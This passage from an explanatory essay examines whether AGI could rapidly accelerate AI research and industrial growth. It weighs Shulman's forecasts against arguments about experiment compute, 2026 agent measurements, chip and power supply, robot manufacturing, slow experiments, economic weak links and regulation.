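Davidson replies, in his 2025 work for Forethought with Daniel Eth, that better methods would also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second model doesn't allow for this. A more efficient method reduces the compute needed for a small experiment, but it also makes the best model a developer can train more advanced, and a full-size test of that model still takes as many chips as before. So the two sides disagree partly about how much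 researchers can learn from small experiments. If a run using a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, a developer can do 1,000 of them with the compute for one full-size run. To sustain the acceleration, though, AIs would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small runs.

Patel asked Shulman how AIs could get quick feedback if testing an idea meant a $10 million training run. Shulman agreed that experiments on very large models would be expensive, and expected researchers to rely more on small networks and on simple mathematics and programming problems.

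According to Forethought, the number of near-full-size experiments that developers can run hasn't grown, because models have grown along with the supply of compute, yet software has still improved quickly. Past progress evidently didn't need more and more of these experiments, but that doesn't show that the same number could support research at ten times the pace.

Researchers' guesses also suggest that compute matters less than the formula implies. In interviews for the forecast *AI 2027*, they said that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40 percent, while the formula gives 68 percent. But they were imagining a modest change to their present jobs, whereas a thousandfold increase in workers would leave each one with a thousandth of the compute for experiments.

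Later work hasn't resolved the dispute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not model experiment compute but warns that it could hold back progress.

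AIs could get more from a fixed supply of chips by choosing better experiments. *TastyBench*, a LessWrong post about measuring this ability, describes it as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiments can run fewer. In the Forethought formula, learning twice as much from the same experiment compute would make research about 1.4 times as fast. This is a smaller gain than from having 30 times as many workers, but it needs no extra chips.

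### Measurements from 2026

Agents are doing more of the everyday work of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of research tasks that the company's coding agents finish without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, that share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

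Even if agents did 46 percent of all research work instantly, and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go less than twice as fast. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Monitoring saves researchers' time but doesn't make the training run finish sooner. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development.

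The number of agents is an even poorer guide to the speed of research. By September 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents run. It doesn't measure how many experiments succeed or how much the models improve.

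AI can speed up a lab's research without making its progress keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what it would take for AI progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That is too little for progress to keep accelerating by itself, although they say the gain has been increasing.

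Their estimate describes AI that helps human researchers, so it may understate what a full AGI could do. But they also expect AI to speed up some parts of the work more than others, which could produce a burst of progress that soon slows. If software runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, even a million AI engineers can at most double its efficiency.

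## How far would the physical world hold the workers back?

Physical limits affect Shulman's argument in two ways. Shortages of chips, memory and electricity limit how many AI workers there can be. Shortages of laboratories, machines and manual labor limit what those workers can do outside a computer, and either kind of shortage could occur without the other.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Shulman expected the changes that need the least new equipment to come first. He expected software changes, then new chip designs, whose first chips take a few months to make, and then new chip factories and large numbers of robots.

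In a 2024 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he repeated that a chip could pay for itself within weeks, at a price of about $30,000 for an H100. But that price depends on TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, spreading the cost of its factories over many years. In 2022 TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion, and its plant and equipment were worth about $100 billion. To pay for a second set of factories out of one year's sales, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. Even if the whole price of an H100 rose by the same factor, the chip would pay for itself in about a month of continuous work at $100 an hour.

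A quick payback gives developers a reason to order more chips, but supply also depends on how fast factories can make them. Wiblin pointed out that chip factories take years to build. Shulman replied that chipmakers expand cautiously because they fear a fall in demand, and that they struggle to find and train skilled staff. He argued that AGI would supply the skills and that its value would keep demand high. He added that some makers of complex products had grown by 30 or 50 percent a year for many years. Growth at those rates doubles output in roughly two years, so it isn't a precedent for doubling in months.

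Memory also sets a minimum number of chips for running a model, even when those chips have computing power to spare. Shulman estimates that an H100 performs about as many operations per second as a human brain but holds much less in memory. A developer might therefore have to spread a very large model across 1,000 chips, which together could run it thousands of times as often as a brain runs.

Electricity makes up a larger share of the cost of computing as chips get cheaper. Shulman told Patel in 2023 that energy was approaching 10 percent of that cost. If it reached 10 percent and mass production then made chips ten times cheaper, energy would be more than half of the remaining cost. He was optimistic about supply, because the best solar panels in sunny places take only about eight months to produce as much energy as was used to make them. He thought another tenfold improvement could let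 solar capacity double in about a month.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is much more cautious about the early years. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AGI arrived, and another two to double again. AI could grow faster than that for a while by taking power from other users or by doing more work with the same power.

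### From software to robots

In 2023 Shulman described how AI could move from data centres into industry. Because factories then made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year and good robot hands were scarce, AI would begin by directing human workers. An untrained worker could wear a headset connected to a phone, whose camera and microphone would let an expert AI follow the job and explain each movement.

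Shulman supposed that physical hand movements make up about 10 percent of work, since even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. If AI took over the thinking, people could supply about ten times as much manual labour. He also thought that AI coaching could make typical workers around the world five or ten times as productive, though he ignored the time needed to build tools for them. That is a large omission, because even workers with perfect instructions need equipment such as cranes.

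These workers would help convert car factories to make robots. Shulman said the car industry made over 60 million vehicles a year, and that the same mass of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. The figures fit if a car weighs 1.5 tonnes and a robot 90 kilograms, because both totals are then 90 million tonnes. He compared the conversion to American industry's switch to military production in the Second World War, which took several years without AI.

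An estimate based on cost gives fewer robots than one based on mass. The car industry's revenue of about $2 trillion a year equals $22 per kilogram of car, or $2,000 for a 90-kilogram robot. Binder expects a humanoid robot to cost tens of thousands of dollars even when made in the same volumes as cars. Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000, and at that price $2 trillion would buy 100 million robots. Shulman expected costs to fall tenfold or more, from $50,000 to perhaps $5,000, which would allow 400 million. Making a billion a year would therefore require even cheaper robots or a much larger industry.

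In Binder's own model, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years of AGI. Robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. But the forecast depends on AGI being able to control robots well enough for general work. Binder infers that it could from the skills that remote jobs require.

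### How quickly could industry double?

Shulman began by estimating how soon a robot would pay for itself. A factory worker might earn $50,000 a year, and he thought a robot working around the clock with the skill of the best workers could produce a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year. If the robot cost $50,000, it would pay for itself in months.

But he warned that the financial return would differ from the physical one. Once robots are common, their work no longer sells at today's wages, while building another robot still takes metal, energy and machine time. Growth depends on how long the robots, chips and factories take to duplicate everything, including themselves.

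Doubling industry in a year would raise the factory cost of each robot. Suppose a $1 billion factory makes 100,000 robots a year for ten years. Spread over a million robots, the factory adds $1,000 to the cost of each. If industry has to double in one year, most of the return has to come from the first year's robots, and the factory adds up to $10,000 to each. Shulman expected savings to offset this increase. AI would replace expensive skilled labour, and production on a huge scale and better designs would also lower costs. He concluded that the number of robots could double in less than a year at first, and later every few months.

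The tenfold saving is a judgment, and a smaller saving would mean a longer doubling time. Shulman also pointed to living things, such as duckweed, which can double in a couple of days. Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms grow more slowly. Shulman replied that this is partly because they have to find food, and that farm chickens with unlimited feed grow far larger in six weeks than wild adults. These examples show that physics allows rapid copying, but they are weak evidence of how fast a chip factory can build another one.

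Binder tested the idea with data on American industry. The government's 2017 input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Binder assumed that robots did all the labour and that the economy reinvested everything it made, then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. Output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. When only half the output was reinvested, doubling took 20 months.

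These results are cautious in that they need no new technology, but they describe an economy that is already fully automated. If growth starts from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double, because robots and the machine tools to make them are scarce. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would also lengthen the later doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs. *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought essay, similarly estimates that AI-directed human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that robot factories using current technology could then copy themselves about once a year.

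Both estimates support Shulman's claim that industry could grow far faster than it does now, but not that it could double every few months without better technology. Developing that technology may require slow experiments.

### Experiments that take their own time

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five limits on what extra intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. Cells grow at their own speed, and animal experiments can take months. Ten three-month experiments that must run one after another take two and a half years. More thinking also can't make up for data nobody has collected. Physicists, for example, have many theories they can't choose between without results from more powerful particle accelerators.

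Amodei still expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most of the progress, and that many of them could have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. More good researchers could have shortened that delay, and they could also work on many independent discoveries at once. But he is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

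Better ideas can save time in medical trials. Amodei says many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. COVID vaccines worked well and won approval in nine months. Ageing takes decades, so a treatment for it is harder to test quickly unless researchers find early signs that reliably predict the result.

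*80,000 Hours* asked Shulman about similar delays. He agreed that fast growth could run into steps that need a fixed amount of time, such as waiting for a crystal to grow or metal to cool, but said he had found no good candidate for one that would prevent such growth. Chemists and materials scientists can run many experiments at once, and better simulations can replace some of them, as AlphaFold has done by predicting the shapes of proteins. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply to Amodei's essay, likewise questions how anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the limits he describes.

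Amodei and Shulman are partly discussing different things. Slow experiments delay new medicines and materials, but a factory can make more of an existing robot without waiting for a discovery. Construction time is a more direct problem for Shulman's forecast. If everything else took only months, construction time would matter even more than it does in Binder's calculation.

### Weak links in the economy

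A car factory with unlimited engineers still can't finish a car without tyres. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such limiting tasks weak links. In their model every task is necessary, and unlimited amounts of some can't replace the rest. If AI makes unlimited output possible for tasks that account for a share s of the economy, total output rises by a factor of:

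(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The paper sets σ, this time the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3 and assumes that cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy. Unlimited automation of that work then raises output by only about 19 percent (the paper gives 18). With an elasticity of 0.75, output would more than triple.

The formula holds the rest of the economy fixed, including the number of people working in it, but Shulman's plan starts by moving people from office jobs into physical ones. Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that the freed workers could double the labour available for the remaining tasks. If they did, and the stock of machines stayed the same, the model would give a gain of about 48 percent.

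This also explains a much larger disagreement about what would happen if machines could do everything except 5 percent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti's formula makes output 3.6 times as large. Binder says production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people from all the other jobs could move to the remaining ones. That assumes they can do those jobs, which is more plausible with AI guidance.

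Which tasks remain for people also matters. Jones and Tonetti suggest that running kindergarten classes, looking after patients with dementia and rewiring old buildings will still require people for some decades. Binder replies that an economy can build more factories without automating childcare. Electrical work is different because factories need wiring too.

Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Binder counts physical output, while Jones and Tonetti estimate the value of everything people buy. If machines become abundant and cheap, their number can grow much faster than the economy's total value. Shulman gave the example of farming. It shrank from most of the economy to a small part as other work became more important, while society became hundreds of times richer.

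Jones and Tonetti forecast growth of only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has across American business. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, their forecast is 9.6 percent by 2040, and growth then explodes before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts their fastest scenario at 13 percent for 2040 but predicts at least 30 percent, expecting automation to come sooner.

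Jones and Tonetti base both of their scenarios on past rates of automation, so neither describes an AGI that can suddenly do all computer work. Their historical data are also rough, because they estimated which tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". The general point doesn't depend on those numbers. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, so the largest gains come late.

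### Laws and institutions

People may also be slow to use what AI makes possible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. Companies have to make systems reliable and safe enough to use, then reorganise their work around them, while laws and social norms adjust.

Binder thinks this would delay rapid growth by a few years at most, because AGI would be more like a supply of skilled workers than a new machine. He notes that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. But opening a chatbot account is much easier than rebuilding a factory, so that comparison is weak evidence of how fast heavy industry would adopt AGI.

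On regulation, Shulman argued that some country would allow the construction because the profits would be enormous. Dubai, he said, had attracted business by making it easy to build. Countries that restricted nuclear power lost only a modest amount, because France could build reactors but couldn't supply the whole world with cheap electricity. A country full of robots, by contrast, could export their products, expand abroad and gain a military advantage. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Binder, also gives a doubling time of about a year even with heavy regulation.

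A country that wanted to do this would still need advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most powerful ones, so a few governments could obstruct that country for some time. Shulman accepted that the great powers might agree to slow down, perhaps so that the economy doubled every year instead of every month. He doubted they would restrict growth much further, since each would fear that the others were moving faster.
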